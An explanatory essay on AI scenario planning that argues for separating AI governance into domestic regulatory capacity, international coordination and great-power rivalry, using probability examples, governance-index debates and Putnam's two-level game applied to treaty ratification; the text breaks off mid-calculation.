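# One governance axis or several in AI scenarios: domestic regulation, international coordination and great-power rivalry

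## Scenario axes and the three things "AI governance" can mean

AI governance is the set of laws, international agreements, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Writers who sketch possible futures for AI often reduce it to a single axis. At one end, states regulate AI firmly and work together. At the other, they regulate little and race each other to build the most powerful systems. This axis combines how well states can regulate AI at home, how far they coordinate with each other, and how intensely the great powers compete. Using one axis is a reasonable simplification if these three nearly always move together, but if they often vary independently, a planner who relies on it will overlook plausible futures.

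### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a plausible account of one possible future, presented alongside others that differ from it in some important way. This wording condenses a definition that *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) assembled from existing ones. Spaniol and Rowland searched a library of books, reports and articles for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", kept the 77 statements that defined the term, and counted the words. "Future" appeared in 53 of the statements. The other common words concerned events outside the users' control, plausibility, narrative form and membership of a set. Most of the texts came from the "intuitive logics" tradition of scenario work, which values plausibility over probability, so the definition also emphasizes plausibility.

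A forecast gives a probability or a date, such as the chance that the United States and China will sign an AI treaty by 2030. A scenario writer assumes that they have signed it, works out what follows for a regulator or a chip maker, and then writes another account in which the talks collapse. According to the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward*, scenarios show what might happen without claiming to show what will. The two methods overlap in practice. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) catalogues 23 techniques for building scenarios, and a few of them calculate a probability for each result.

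AI progress has been hard to forecast. Katzke (2024), in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, points to a 2019 tournament on AI progress at the forecasting site Metaculus, where by one analysis the forecasters only narrowly beat chance (another analysis, of different questions, found that they did better). He also cites a long tournament on existential risk in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records argued for months without converging. He concludes that planners should use scenarios alongside forecasts, partly to find out which questions are worth forecasting. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, add that an official who is told an event has a 20 percent chance learns little about whether a given action would change that chance.

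Scenario planning is older than the worry about AI. In the late 1950s, analysts at RAND, the American research organisation, began describing states of the world in which they could compare weapons and strategies, and Herman Kahn borrowed the word "scenario" from Hollywood. Pierre Wack developed a business version at the oil company Shell in the 1970s. Peter Schwartz's 1991 bestseller *The Art of the Long View* made the two-by-two matrix the default technique.

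### How axes generate scenarios

A scenario axis is a line between two contrasting outcomes of one uncertainty. Scenario builders use axes to tell their scenarios apart. The question "How capable will AI be in 2030?" becomes an axis once they choose its two ends, such as "little better than today" and "better than experts at nearly everything".

The two-by-two matrix needs two such lines. A guide from UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, describes the usual procedure. A team lists the forces that could shape its subject, ranks them by impact and uncertainty, and picks two. It defines two clear extremes for each force and crosses the two pairs to produce four quadrants. Each quadrant outlines a possible future, such as "very capable AI, weak governance". The team expands each outline into a story and discusses what it would mean for the decision at hand.

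Scenarios do not have to use two axes. Katzke gives examples with one, including the economist Anton Korinek's three scenarios, which differ only in how soon human-level AI arrives. Katzke then combines Korinek's three timelines with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, which gives nine scenarios. The number grows quickly as axes are added. With *n* axes and *k* values on each, there are *k* to the power *n* combinations, so five axes with three values each give 243. In a study that Katzke reviews, Kilian and colleagues used 14 variables and got 15,116,544 combinations.

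Some analysts take the variables one at a time because there are so many combinations. Hua and Belfield, whose five variables allowed 486, did this when they examined how well European competition law would hold up under different paths of AI development. Katzke objects that the value of one variable can change what another means. Most people worried about AI risk would rather have twenty years to prepare than five, but if AI were easy to make safe, the shorter wait might be better. An analyst who looked at timelines and safety separately would miss this.

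Most practitioners instead cut the list down. In the standard approach, as Roth et al. (2024) describe it, the team lists many uncertain factors and keeps only the two most important. Bishop and colleagues admire the two-by-two matrix but judge it "almost impossible" to capture the uncertainties of the future in two dimensions.

Technical progress nearly always takes up one of the two axes in AI scenarios, leaving a single axis for all of politics. Writers are therefore tempted to use a composite axis, which moves several variables together as if they were one. A broad label like "governance" also makes meetings easier. *Practicing the scenario axes technique*, an ethnographic study of professional futurists in the Netherlands, describes axes as a device for aligning people who see the future differently. But a group can agree on the word "governance" while one member is thinking of inspectors,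 another of treaties and a third of export controls.

### The three variables

Domestic regulatory capacity is a state's ability to make, monitor and enforce binding rules on AI within its own territory. The definition adapts one in *Even Giants* (2022), a paper on how jurisdictions project their market rules abroad. Bach and Newman (2007) used regulatory capacity to explain why Europe shapes rules worldwide in ways its market size cannot account for. Applied to AI, their argument suggests that a country may have a huge AI industry but no agency able to supervise it.

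One sign of high capacity would be a regulator that has inspected a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI systems) and made it change or delay a release. A sign of low capacity would be that frontier developers follow only rules they wrote themselves. The second sign is ambiguous, because a government that chooses to leave its companies alone looks much like one that could not restrain them. Statutes, budgets and technical staff help to tell the two apart.

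International coordination is the extent to which states adopt common rules or commitments on AI and keep them. Adoption alone is not enough, because governments later ignore much of what they sign. Coordination would be high if inspectors from an international body were checking AI data centres in both the United States and China. It is low when each jurisdiction issues its own framework and no one can settle the conflicts between them. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes the situation in March 2026 in roughly those terms, calling it a "weak regime complex", or a loose collection of overlapping institutions. One of its examples is Singapore, which published its own framework for AI agents in January 2026.

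International coordination needs different institutions from domestic regulation, and the two can arrive at different times. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes four separate steps: national regulation of frontier AI, an international agency, an agreement on chips and a partnership of American allies. In the nuclear precedent for this proposal, countries built up their domestic regulation of nuclear power over about seventy years. The paper puts the age of the International Atomic Energy Agency at 67 years and that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty at 56.

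Great-power rivalry is the intensity of strategic competition between leading powers, above all the United States and China. A clear sign of high rivalry is one power using export controls to deny the other advanced chips. Rivalry is low when chips, models and researchers move between the two countries under ordinary trade and visa rules.

Domestic regulation, international coordination and great-power rivalry are separate variables, though people have good reasons for combining them. According to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), rivalry makes governments less willing to share risk assessments or reveal vulnerabilities across borders. This hurts coordination, but the same paper argues that partial coordination can begin at home, between two friendly governments or among companies, without a global agreement. Some of the links between the three are also the opposite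 of what a single axis would imply. *Who Governs the Machine?* treats the American and Chinese AI action plans and the reach of the European Union's AI Act beyond its borders as instruments of geopolitical competition. Where a state regulates to gain an advantage over others, firm domestic rules and intense rivalry rise together.

### Eight combinations, two of them on the line

If each of the three variables can only be high or low, there are eight combinations. The composite axis connects two of them: high capacity and high coordination with low rivalry at one end, and the reverse at the other. It cannot show the other six, which are mixed futures. In the table, "high" coordination includes common rules among allies as well as rules that bind the rival powers.

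| Domestic regulatory capacity | International coordination | Great-power rivalry | The world in one line | On the composite axis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | States enforce firm rules at home, keep common rules abroad and feel little pressure to race. | Yes: the "strong and cooperative" end |
| High | High | High | Rivals compete hard, yet enforce rules at home and keep some common limits, within alliances or across them. | No: mixed future |
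| High | Low | Low | Each country regulates firmly in its own way, and companies face a patchwork of rules in a calm world. | No: mixed future |
| High | Low | High | Rival states hold their own AI companies on a tight rein and agree on nothing with each other. | No: mixed future |
| Low | High | Low | Friendly governments adopt common commitments but lack the agencies to make companies obey. | No: mixed future |
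| Low | High | High | Governments strike agreements in the middle of a race and cannot enforce them on their own developers. | No: mixed future |
| Low | Low | Low | The powers are not racing, few public rules exist, and companies largely govern themselves. | No: mixed future |
| Low | Low | High | Governments race, regulate little and share no rules. | Yes: the "weak and racing" end |

A little algebra shows why a finer scale does not help. Score capacity (*D*), coordination (*C*) and rivalry (*R*) from 0 to 1, and let *g* be a position on the composite axis. The axis then fixes all three at once:

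*D* = *g*, *C* = *g*, *R* = 1 − *g*

The eight combinations are the corners of a cube, and the composite axis is one diagonal through it. At its midpoint, *g* = 0.5, all three variables have middling values. A world with excellent regulators and no treaties has the same average of *D* and *C*, but it lies elsewhere on the cube, and its regulators face different problems. If planners score each variable from 1 to 5 instead, the composite axis passes through five of the 125 combinations.

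The composite axis leaves out six of the eight possible futures, but that count alone doesn't show how much is lost. Some of these mixed futures could be so unlikely or unstable that a planner can safely ignore them. If all six were, the composite axis would lose nothing of value.

Another weakness of the composite axis is that one end looks good and the other bad. Bishop and colleagues report that scenario builders once commonly offered clients a best case, a worst case and something in between, but stopped because clients almost always chose the middle and ignored the rest. An axis from "strong and cooperative" to "weak and racing" encourages readers to do the same.

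### Testing a policy against the scenarios

Officials use scenarios to find out whether a policy would work in more than one future. The UK government's template, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), is a grid with policy options down the side and scenarios across the top. The team writes "Robust", "Modify" or "Will not work" in each cell, so policies are tested only against the futures included in the grid.

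A hypothetical law might require frontier developers to obtain a licence before they train a very large model. In the strong and cooperative world it does well, because the agency can enforce it and similar rules abroad leave developers little reason to move. In the weak and racing world it fails. The grid now rates the law "Robust" in the first world and "Will not work" in the second, but three things changed at once, so the official cannot tell what made the difference or which repair is needed. The agency may have been too weak, developers may have moved to a country without licences, or ministers may have waived the law for fear of falling behind a rival.

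Mixed futures separate them. If the agency is strong and rivalry is low but there is no coordination, developers will likely relocate, and the drafters might respond by applying the law to every model sold in the country, wherever its developer trained it. If rivalry is high as well, they also have to decide who may grant a waiver and on what grounds. If the agency is weak but relations are friendly and common rules are in place, the licence probably fails again, and another treaty wouldn't help until someone hires inspectors. These are guesses about an invented law, but drafters using a grid with only the two composite worlds would have had no reason to ask these questions.

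Merging the axes also blurs the line between what an official can control and what she can't. In Spaniol and Rowland's definition, a scenario describes forces beyond its users' control, and Katzke notes that what is fixed for one actor may be something another can change. Great-power rivalry is mostly outside a national regulator's control, but domestic capacity is partly her own work. A scenario that starts from strong domestic regulation therefore assumes the success of the policy she wants to test. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) avoids this problem for British users by leaving out any intervention by the UK government.

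Crossing the eight governance futures with only two levels of AI capability gives sixteen scenarios, more than most workshops could consider seriously in an afternoon. Planners have to choose among them, and their choice affects what governments prepare for. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) grouped AI emergencies by type of threat and found about as much variation within a type as between types. It concluded that planners should pay more attention to the axes of their scenarios than to the labels on the threats. A planning team with room for only four columns might therefore keep both ends of the composite axis and use the other two for whichever mixed futures would change its policy most.

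## When correlated variables can share one axis

A team with room for only four scenarios has good practical reasons to merge variables, and official guidance permits it. In *The Futures Toolkit*, the UK's Government Office for Science advises teams to sort their uncertainties into two clusters, then either pick the most important uncertainty from each cluster or turn the cluster into one overarching axis. The office's own Net Zero Society project used an axis of "social cohesion and institutional trust", with three narrower axes beneath it: private or shared ownership, business compliance with emissions targets, and public trust in government. The resulting matrix is easy to draw and explain. Even *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method*, an article on the problems with such matrices, describes their apparent simplicity as highly attractive.

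Merging variables into one axis loses little information when they move together. If trusted governments nearly always come with compliant businesses, a workshop that treats the two separately will spend time on futures that hardly ever happen. The toolkit says the two main axes should be independent, but its instructions for building them include no check on whether the variables within one axis move together. For AI governance, that means checking whether strong domestic capacity, strong coordination and low rivalry occur together often enough to share an axis.

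### How many futures a merged axis hides

Suppose each of the three variables is equally likely to be high or low, with rivalry reversed so that "high" means low rivalry. The composite axis then runs from "all high" to "all low", and every other combination is a mixed future. Suppose also that each pair of variables has correlation *r*, where 0 means the two are independent and 1 means they always match.

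For two variables of this kind, the correlation equals the chance that they match minus the chance that they differ. The chance that they differ is therefore (1 − *r*)/2. Three variables form three pairs, so the expected number of differing pairs is 3(1 − *r*)/2. In a mixed future one variable stands against the other two, which means that exactly two pairs differ. At either end of the axis no pair differs. The expected number of differing pairs is therefore also twice the probability of a mixed future, which gives:

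P(mixed) = 3(1 − *r*)/4

The usual statistical test of whether one axis is enough gives a more comforting number. Principal components analysis looks for the weighted sum of the variables that keeps as much of their variation as possible, and this sum is the first principal component. Scale each variable to have variance 1, so that the total is 3. If every pair has the same positive correlation, the best sum weights all three equally and has variance 1 + 2*r*. Its share of the total is:

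Share of variance = (1 + 2*r*)/3

| Correlation *r* | Chance that any two variables match | Probability of a mixed future | Variance on the first principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 37.5% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 15% | 87% |

At a correlation of 0.5, one axis captures two-thirds of the variance, but three in eight futures are still mixed. Even at 0.8, about one in seven is mixed. The correlation would have to exceed 0.93 for mixed futures to fall below 5 percent.

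Both columns are correct. The variance share measures how well a score fits on average, and a score can fit well without identifying the future it came from. If each high variable counts as +1 and each low one as −1, the ends of the axis score +3 and −3, and a world with two high variables scores +1. Worlds with no coordination, weak regulators or intense rivalry as their one low variable all score +1, so all three look like fairly good governance on the axis.

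When correlations are unequal, a single axis can leave out a variable entirely. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard guide to building country indices, warns that principal components analysis minimises the contribution of any indicator that does not move with the others. If capacity and coordination correlate at 0.8 and rivalry is independent of both, the first component explains 60 percent of the variance but gives rivalry a weight of zero. A planner who relied on that component would drop great-power rivalry from the scenarios, even though its independence is the best reason to keep it.

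The even odds are a simplification. If each variable is high with probability *p*, the chance of a mixed future is 3*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), which is smaller when the odds are lopsided. A pessimist who gives each variable a one-in-five chance of being high, with a correlation of 0.5, would put the chance of a mixed future at 24 percent. But capacity and coordination would then both be strong only 12 percent of the time, so mixed futures are at least twice as likely as the "strong and cooperative" end that the axis does show.

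### When the difference changes a decision

A planner can accept a single axis that hides some futures if those futures would not change her decision. Suppose a ministry must choose between two uses of its AI budget. A programme of joint inspections needs competent inspectors at home and foreign partners who will let them in. Its benefit is 10 if domestic capacity and international coordination are both strong, and zero otherwise. A hedge, such as training for emergencies, has a benefit of 4 in every future.

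On a merged axis, capacity and coordination are either both strong or both weak. If the two cases are equally likely, the programme is worth 5 on average, which is more than the hedge is worth.

With two separate variables, the chance that both are strong is (1 + *r*)/4, because they match with probability (1 + *r*)/2 and half of the matches are strong. At a correlation of 0.5, that chance is 37.5 percent, which makes the programme worth 3.75, less than the hedge. Above the break-even correlation of 0.6, the merged axis leads to the right choice but still overstates the programme's value.

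Merging can also make a policy look worse than it is. Suppose a scheme for reporting AI incidents works if either domestic regulators or foreign partners collect the reports. It is worth 10 when at least one of the two is strong, which happens 62.5 percent of the time at the same correlation. Its expected value is therefore 6.25, but merging the axes lowers that to 5, so a planner would wrongly choose a safe option worth 6.

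For some policies, merging two correlated variables into one axis does not change the average result. If a programme earns 5 for strong capacity and another 5 for strong coordination, and each has an even chance of being strong, its expected value is 5 whatever the correlation, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Merging only exaggerates the spread of results, which matters to a risk-averse planner. However, merging does distort the average for policies that need several conditions at once, or only one of several. Many AI policies probably need several at once, such as a rule that fails without both an enforcer and a foreign partner.

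Merging the axes also overstates the value of waiting. If the ministry can wait to see whether domestic capacity is strong, it can choose the programme when it is (worth 7.5, since coordination then follows three times in four) and the hedge when it isn't. Waiting is then worth 5.75 on average. The merged axis gives a value of 7, because on that axis strong domestic capacity always comes with international coordination.

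### Symptoms of one cause, or separate contributions

Statisticians call a composite reflective when its parts are effects of one underlying cause. Thermometer readings from the mouth and the ear both reflect body temperature, so they should agree, and a doctor who loses one still has most of the information. A composite is formative when its parts make up the total. A household's wealth is the sum of its savings, house and pension. These need not rise and fall together, and leaving out the house changes what "wealth" means.

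A single governance axis is easiest to defend if governance is reflective, meaning that one underlying cause drives domestic regulation, international coordination and great-power rivalry. For instance, a frightening AI accident might persuade governments to hire inspectors, sign agreements and stop racing. If no such common cause dominates, "governance" is only a total of separate variables, and an official who strengthens a regulator shouldn't expect a treaty to follow.

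Researchers have had the same argument about the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which score more than 200 economies on six dimensions, including regulatory quality, rule of law and control of corruption. The indicators do not measure AI policy, but the statistical problem is the same. In *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, Langbein and Knack (2010) ran factor and path analyses on the six scores and concluded that all six seemed to measure one broad concept.

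Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2010), who built the indicators, replied to that article that one cannot tell from a high correlation what caused it. People with degrees earn more, for example, but this could be because university taught them useful skills or because clever people get both degrees and good jobs. Likewise, weak accountability may foster corruption, corruption may undermine accountability, or something called "good government" may drive both. Kaufmann and colleagues add that even a proven causal link would not invalidate the data on either variable, and that education and earnings would both still be worth measuring.

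Two correlated variables can still be distinct, in AI scenarios as elsewhere. They may move together by historical accident, and a new government or technology can then change one without the other. Langbein and Knack's finding is still somewhat useful to a planner who wants only a rough ranking of countries, since six scores that rise and fall together won't improve the ranking much over a single score.

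The World Bank's current method combines sources within each of six governance dimensions but does not combine the dimensions into an overall index, although their scores tend to be positively correlated. Within each dimension, the method uses reflective reasoning, in which a statistical model treats every survey question as a noisy signal of something nobody can observe directly and gives more weight to the less noisy sources (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*). Jiang and colleagues think an overall index would be too broad to interpret. They also point out that many sources feed several dimensions, so part of the correlation comes from shared inputs. A scenario workshop can inflate correlations in the same way if the same few participants rate capacity, coordination and rivalry in one sitting and their general optimism affects all three scores.

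Adding up separate contributions has its own risk, because a surplus in one can offset a deficit in another. Index builders call this compensation. The OECD handbook illustrates country profiles with the Technology Achievement Index, on which Finland scored 74 and Japan 70. Finland scored 19 on patents and 86 on the internet, while Japan scored 100 and 21. The totals are nearly equal, but a technology policy designed for one country would address the wrong weakness in the other.

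A different formula can reduce compensation but not remove it. If domestic capacity scores 0.9 and coordination 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5, the same as for a world that scores 0.5 on both. The geometric mean (the square root of the product) is more sensitive to the low score and gives 0.3, but a world that scores 0.3 on both gets the same result. According to the OECD handbook, neither average is suitable where one goal cannot make up for another. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* uses gates instead. Its raters ask whether a government capability applies to a scenario, whether the government could deploy it in time and whether anything could replace it. Each decision rule then combines the conditions it needs without averaging them. For the inspection programme, the gates would be a working regulator and a willing partner.

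### When to split an axis

An imperfect correlation is a reason to consider splitting the axis, but how weak it must be depends on the decision. The inspection programme broke even at a correlation of 0.6, and another policy will have a different break-even point. Nobody can measure the correlation for AI governance with much confidence. The OECD handbook warns against this kind of analysis when the sample is small, and there is only one relationship between the United States and China to observe. A planner is better off trying several values of *r* and checking whether her choice changes.

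The case for separate axes is stronger when the variables have different causes, because that suggests their correlation could break. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used this test to build the scenarios in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. It listed 25 candidate parameters and kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. For example, it dropped public backlash as a cause of other parameters and job losses as an effect of them. Domestic capacity, coordination and rivalry would probably pass the test, at least in part. A budget cut can strip a regulator of staff while a treaty stays in force, and a crisis over Taiwan can intensify rivalry while domestic laws stay in place.

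Variables also deserve separate axes when officials need different tools to change them. For AI, hiring inspectors and negotiating with Beijing are different jobs, usually done by different ministries. The World Bank cautions that even its six separate governance scores are often too coarse for designing specific reforms. High correlation between variables doesn't remove this problem. In an index of how ready companies were for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website correlated at 0.88. The OECD handbook still leaves open whether to count them as two aspects of technology adoption, because statistics alone cannot settle the question.

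The case for separate axes is clearest when the relationship between the variables can change sign. Rivalry might lead one government to relax its AI rules to win a race and another to tighten them for security. Suppose domestic capacity and coordination correlate at +0.5 in one political climate and at −0.5 in another. The inspection programme is worth 3.75 in the first climate and 1.25 in the second. If both climates are equally likely, the overall correlation is zero, even though the variables are strongly related in each. A merged axis, which treats the two as rising together, would be roughly right in the first climate but would get the direction wrong in the second.

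However, more scenarios take more work. *The Futures Toolkit* allows 80 to 120 minutes for participants to fill in four quadrants and the same again to present and discuss them. At that pace, these two steps would take between five and eight hours for eight scenarios. CFG's nine yes-or-no parameters gave 512 combinations. Its team discarded those that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten to avoid overwhelming readers, and acknowledged that this lost some nuanced variations. The pilot for *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* sampled all eight combinations of three axes for each type of threat, and then had enough person-hours to rate only 13 of its 65 government capabilities.

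Planners can save some of this work by using cross-consistency assessment (judging pair by pair which values can occur together) to discard impossible combinations early. Guidance from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, also advises teams to "analyse many, report few". A team can test a policy against every combination in a spreadsheet and write full stories only where the implications differ, which is close to how CFG grouped its scenarios. For the inspection programme, the hedge is the better choice in every world that has a weak regulator, no foreign partners or both, so one story could cover all of them. At a correlation of 0.5, that story has a probability of 62.5 percent, compared with 50 percent on the merged axis.

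## How domestic politics limits international AI agreements

The inspection programme in the previous section needed a capable regulator at home and a willing partner abroad. Domestic politics can limit this kind of cooperation, because legislators may refuse to approve an international agreement, and ministries or companies may refuse to carry it out. A theory from political science explains how these constraints work and gives some idea of whether domestic capacity and international coordination should rise together.

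### Negotiating abroad and ratifying at home

Robert Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as a two-level game. Leaders bargain with each other at the international level, and each has to win domestic approval for whatever they agree. Putnam calls this approval ratification. It includes a vote in the US Senate, but also any other decision that a country needs in order to endorse or implement the deal. For example, ratification fails if trade unions block an austerity programme that their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund, even without a formal vote.

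A country's win-set is the set of agreements that would win domestic approval. Two countries can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap, and larger win-sets are more likely to overlap. According to Putnam, the size of a win-set depends on domestic interests, political institutions and the negotiators' tactics.

Domestic interests matter because ratification is a choice between the proposed deal and no deal. If most people would lose little without a deal, the win-set, or the range of deals that could be ratified, is small. Putnam expected large, self-sufficient countries like the United States to sign fewer agreements for this reason. Requiring a two-thirds vote makes the win-set smaller than requiring a simple majority, while strong party discipline makes it larger. Negotiators can also enlarge it by buying support, as Jimmy Carter's White House did when it offered wavering senators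 public works projects to win votes for the Panama Canal Treaty.

Domestic division sometimes makes an international agreement easier to reach. In one of Putnam's examples, 45 percent of voters would accept deal X but not deal Y, another 45 percent would accept Y but not X, and the remaining 10 percent would prefer either deal to none. Both deals then have 55 percent support. If 90 percent would accept only X, Y would no longer be possible. In AI, one faction might accept safety testing but not limits on training, and another the reverse, which would give a negotiator two possible deals.

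A country's defection from an agreement is voluntary if its leaders could keep the agreement but choose to cheat, and involuntary if they want to keep it but cannot get it ratified. The two are hard for outsiders to tell apart, partly because a leader who cheats has an incentive to blame the legislature.

A small win-set can also be a bargaining advantage. A negotiator can then honestly say that she would accept the other side's proposal but could never get it approved at home. Carter's team used this argument with Panama, warning that the treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators.

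Pressure from abroad can change what people at home will accept, an effect Putnam calls reverberation. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to remove its controls on oil prices. In each government, a minority already wanted the policy but could not get it adopted until foreigners asked for it. One Japanese finance official attributed the result to "seventy percent foreign pressure, 30 percent internal politics". Pressure can also cause a backlash, which Putnam thought more likely when the pressure comes from an adversary. Washington might therefore respond better to a request for AI testing from London than to the same request from Beijing.

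### A deal on a scale of strictness

Suppose countries A and B are negotiating limits on the training of powerful AI models, on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a complete ban). A's legislature would ratify anything from 2 to 5, and B's anything from 4 to 8, so any deal has to lie between 4 and 5.

If A's legislature lowers its ceiling to 4.5, the possible deals run only from 4 to 4.5. A then gets a milder agreement because its negotiator has less freedom. But if the ceiling drops to 3, A can ratify only 2 to 3, and no deal is possible. An election or a lobbying campaign in A could cause this without any change in B's position or any increase in hostility between the two countries. On the composite axis, however, the failed talks would look like a step towards the racing world.

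Negotiators rarely know these limits exactly. Putnam found that the leaders at Bonn were usually wrong about each other's domestic politics. If A's ceiling is equally likely to be anywhere from 3 to 5, a deal at 4 (the mildest that B will accept) has a 50 percent chance of ratification, and a deal at 4.5 has a 25 percent chance. B therefore has a reason to settle for less than it wants, or to ask for compensation in case A fails to ratify.

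### SALT II and the test-ban treaty

US President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty to cap long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979. Many senators thought it favoured the Soviet Union, and its approval was already in doubt when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December. Carter then asked the Senate to postpone the debate, and it never voted on the treaty. Rivalry helped to shrink the American win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified. Coordination therefore fell as rivalry rose, which fits a composite governance axis. But the two governments largely kept to the treaty's limits until 1986 without ratifying it, so ratification is an imperfect measure of coordination.

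The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is closer to the example of A and B. It bans all nuclear test explosions, and the United States was the first country to sign it, in 1996. The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against, although the Cold War was over and rivalry with Moscow was far lower than in 1979. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect small tests, or that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing them. Party politics mattered too, as the Republican majority held the vote at short notice after President Clinton had asked for a delay. The treaty needed a two-thirds majority, but 48 votes would have lost under a simple majority as well.

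A treaty that the Senate has not approved stays before it from one Congress to the next, until senators dispose of it or return it to the president, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). A planner should therefore allow for an AI treaty that waits for years and then passes after an election, and for one that waits for decades, as the test-ban treaty has.

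### American routes to an agreement

The United States makes most of its international commitments without a treaty (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*). The alternatives are easier to approve but generally offer the other country less assurance.

| Route | Who has to approve it | How durable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting, then the president | The longest-lasting on average |
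| Congressional-executive agreement | Simple majorities in both houses of Congress, before or after the negotiation | Shorter-lived than a treaty on average, though it has the backing of Congress |
| Sole executive agreement | The president, acting within the president's own powers | Shorter-lived than a treaty on average, and more exposed to a change of president |
| Non-binding instrument | Nobody outside the executive branch | Creates no legal duty, so it depends on political and moral pressure |

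The evidence on durability comes mainly from Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, which analysed 7,966 American agreements in force between 1982 and 2012. Treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements, even after he controlled for other factors. He attributes the difference to the political difficulty of winning Senate approval. A president who accepts that difficulty shows foreign partners that the commitment is serious. The difference may be partly due to selection, because presidents are likely to choose the harder route for promises they already intend to keep. In a reply, Koremenos (2019) points out that Nyarko measures durability by how long an agreement stays on the official list of treaties in force. A country can leave an agreement on that list and still ignore it.

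Even a treaty gives limited protection against changes in domestic politics. Congress can override one in domestic law, which leaves the United States in breach of its international obligation, according to the American Society of International Law's guide *International Agreements and U.S. Law*. Lawyers also dispute whether a president can end a treaty alone. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that few Senate Republicans protested when President Trump withdrew the United States from 66 multinational organisations in January 2026.

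Legislators can shrink the win-set by closing off easier ways to approve agreements. Later that month, a Republican senator introduced a bill to require Senate consent before the country joins or rejoins any climate agreement. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026), lists 23 Republican co-sponsors and no Democrats. A similar law for AI would raise the threshold for approving every future AI deal, even if opinions of AI and China stayed the same.

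AI agreements are also difficult because they have to control private companies. Mulligan notes that many treaties and executive agreements need a further act of Congress before American courts can enforce them. An agreement to limit training runs would probably need one too, unless an existing law already gave an agency the power to stop a developer. Without such a law, the United States could be bound under international law while its developers remained legally free to continue the training runs.

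### What AI research leaves out

Research on AI agreements has concentrated on voluntary defection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on controls built into AI chips, models two states that can either join an agreement or race. It compares kinds of agreement to find which would least increase the first defector's chance of winning. This comparison is useful for studying leaders who want to cheat, but better verification will not persuade a reluctant legislature to ratify an agreement.

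*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead two countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. It models each country as a single player and leaves domestic politics to future work, though it acknowledges that an American party facing a presidential election every four years may make short-term choices that conflict with the country's long-term interest. The model therefore shows at most that two governments might want an agreement, not that either could ratify it.

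Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how countries would leave an agreement. He assumes that NATO members and China have signed a limit on the computing power used in training, and that none of them can halt the others' AI development. Under these assumptions, the main reason to comply is that a violation would damage a country's reputation. Finke recommends letting a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre to date took to construct.

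In Putnam's terms, an exit clause should enlarge the win-set, since legislators risk less by accepting a strict limit they can later escape. But it also weakens the promise each partner receives. In the example above, an exit clause might raise A's ceiling from 3 to 4 and make a deal possible, but B might demand stricter limits to offset the added risk, and the win-sets would again fail to overlap.

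Finke thinks public support for limiting AI is plausible in the United States and Britain, where polls exist. But polls may overstate what a legislature would ratify. Putnam expected people with the most at stake to have special influence on ratification, and the costs of a training limit would fall on a few rich companies while its benefits would be spread across everyone else.

### Whether domestic law widens the win-set

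A country that already regulates AI has less to change when it signs an agreement. If its companies already follow rules at 3 on a strictness scale that starts at 0, a deal at 4 requires one more step instead of four. The companies may support the deal, because without it they would compete with foreign companies that have no such rules. Domestic law can therefore make the lack of a deal worse for companies, which enlarges the win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home.

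Existing laws also give negotiators terms they can reuse. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) points out that domestic rules have set a precedent for regulating models by the number of operations used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes serious risk above 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports above 10²⁶, until President Trump revoked it. The treaty proposals the paper reviews are mostly stricter, with thresholds that begin between 10²¹ and 10²⁵. The strictest would cover models trained with 100,000 times fewer operations than the minimum in Biden's order. A legislature that accepts regulation by training operations could still reject a treaty because its threshold is too low.

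The EU's AI laws may have widened its own win-set, the range of international agreements it could get approved at home, more than those of other countries. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) finds that the EU, which was completing its AI Act at the time, played a central role in shaping the Council of Europe's legally binding convention on AI. *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, published by The Loop, notes that the convention exempts AI used for national security and contains a loophole for the private sector. These gaps probably made the convention acceptable to more governments. Chatham House, a British think tank, sees little sign so far that countries outside Europe are adopting the EU's approach to AI.

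### Weak regulators and broken promises

Putnam defines ratification broadly enough to include implementation, so a weak regulator can cause involuntary defection after a successful vote. A government might sign an agreement in good faith and then find that it has no inspectors who can tell whether a developer is complying.

A rough calculation shows how this could stop a deal. Suppose B gains 10 if A complies with an agreement and loses 5 if A does not. If *q* is the chance that A complies, B's expected gain is:

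10*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 15*q* − 5

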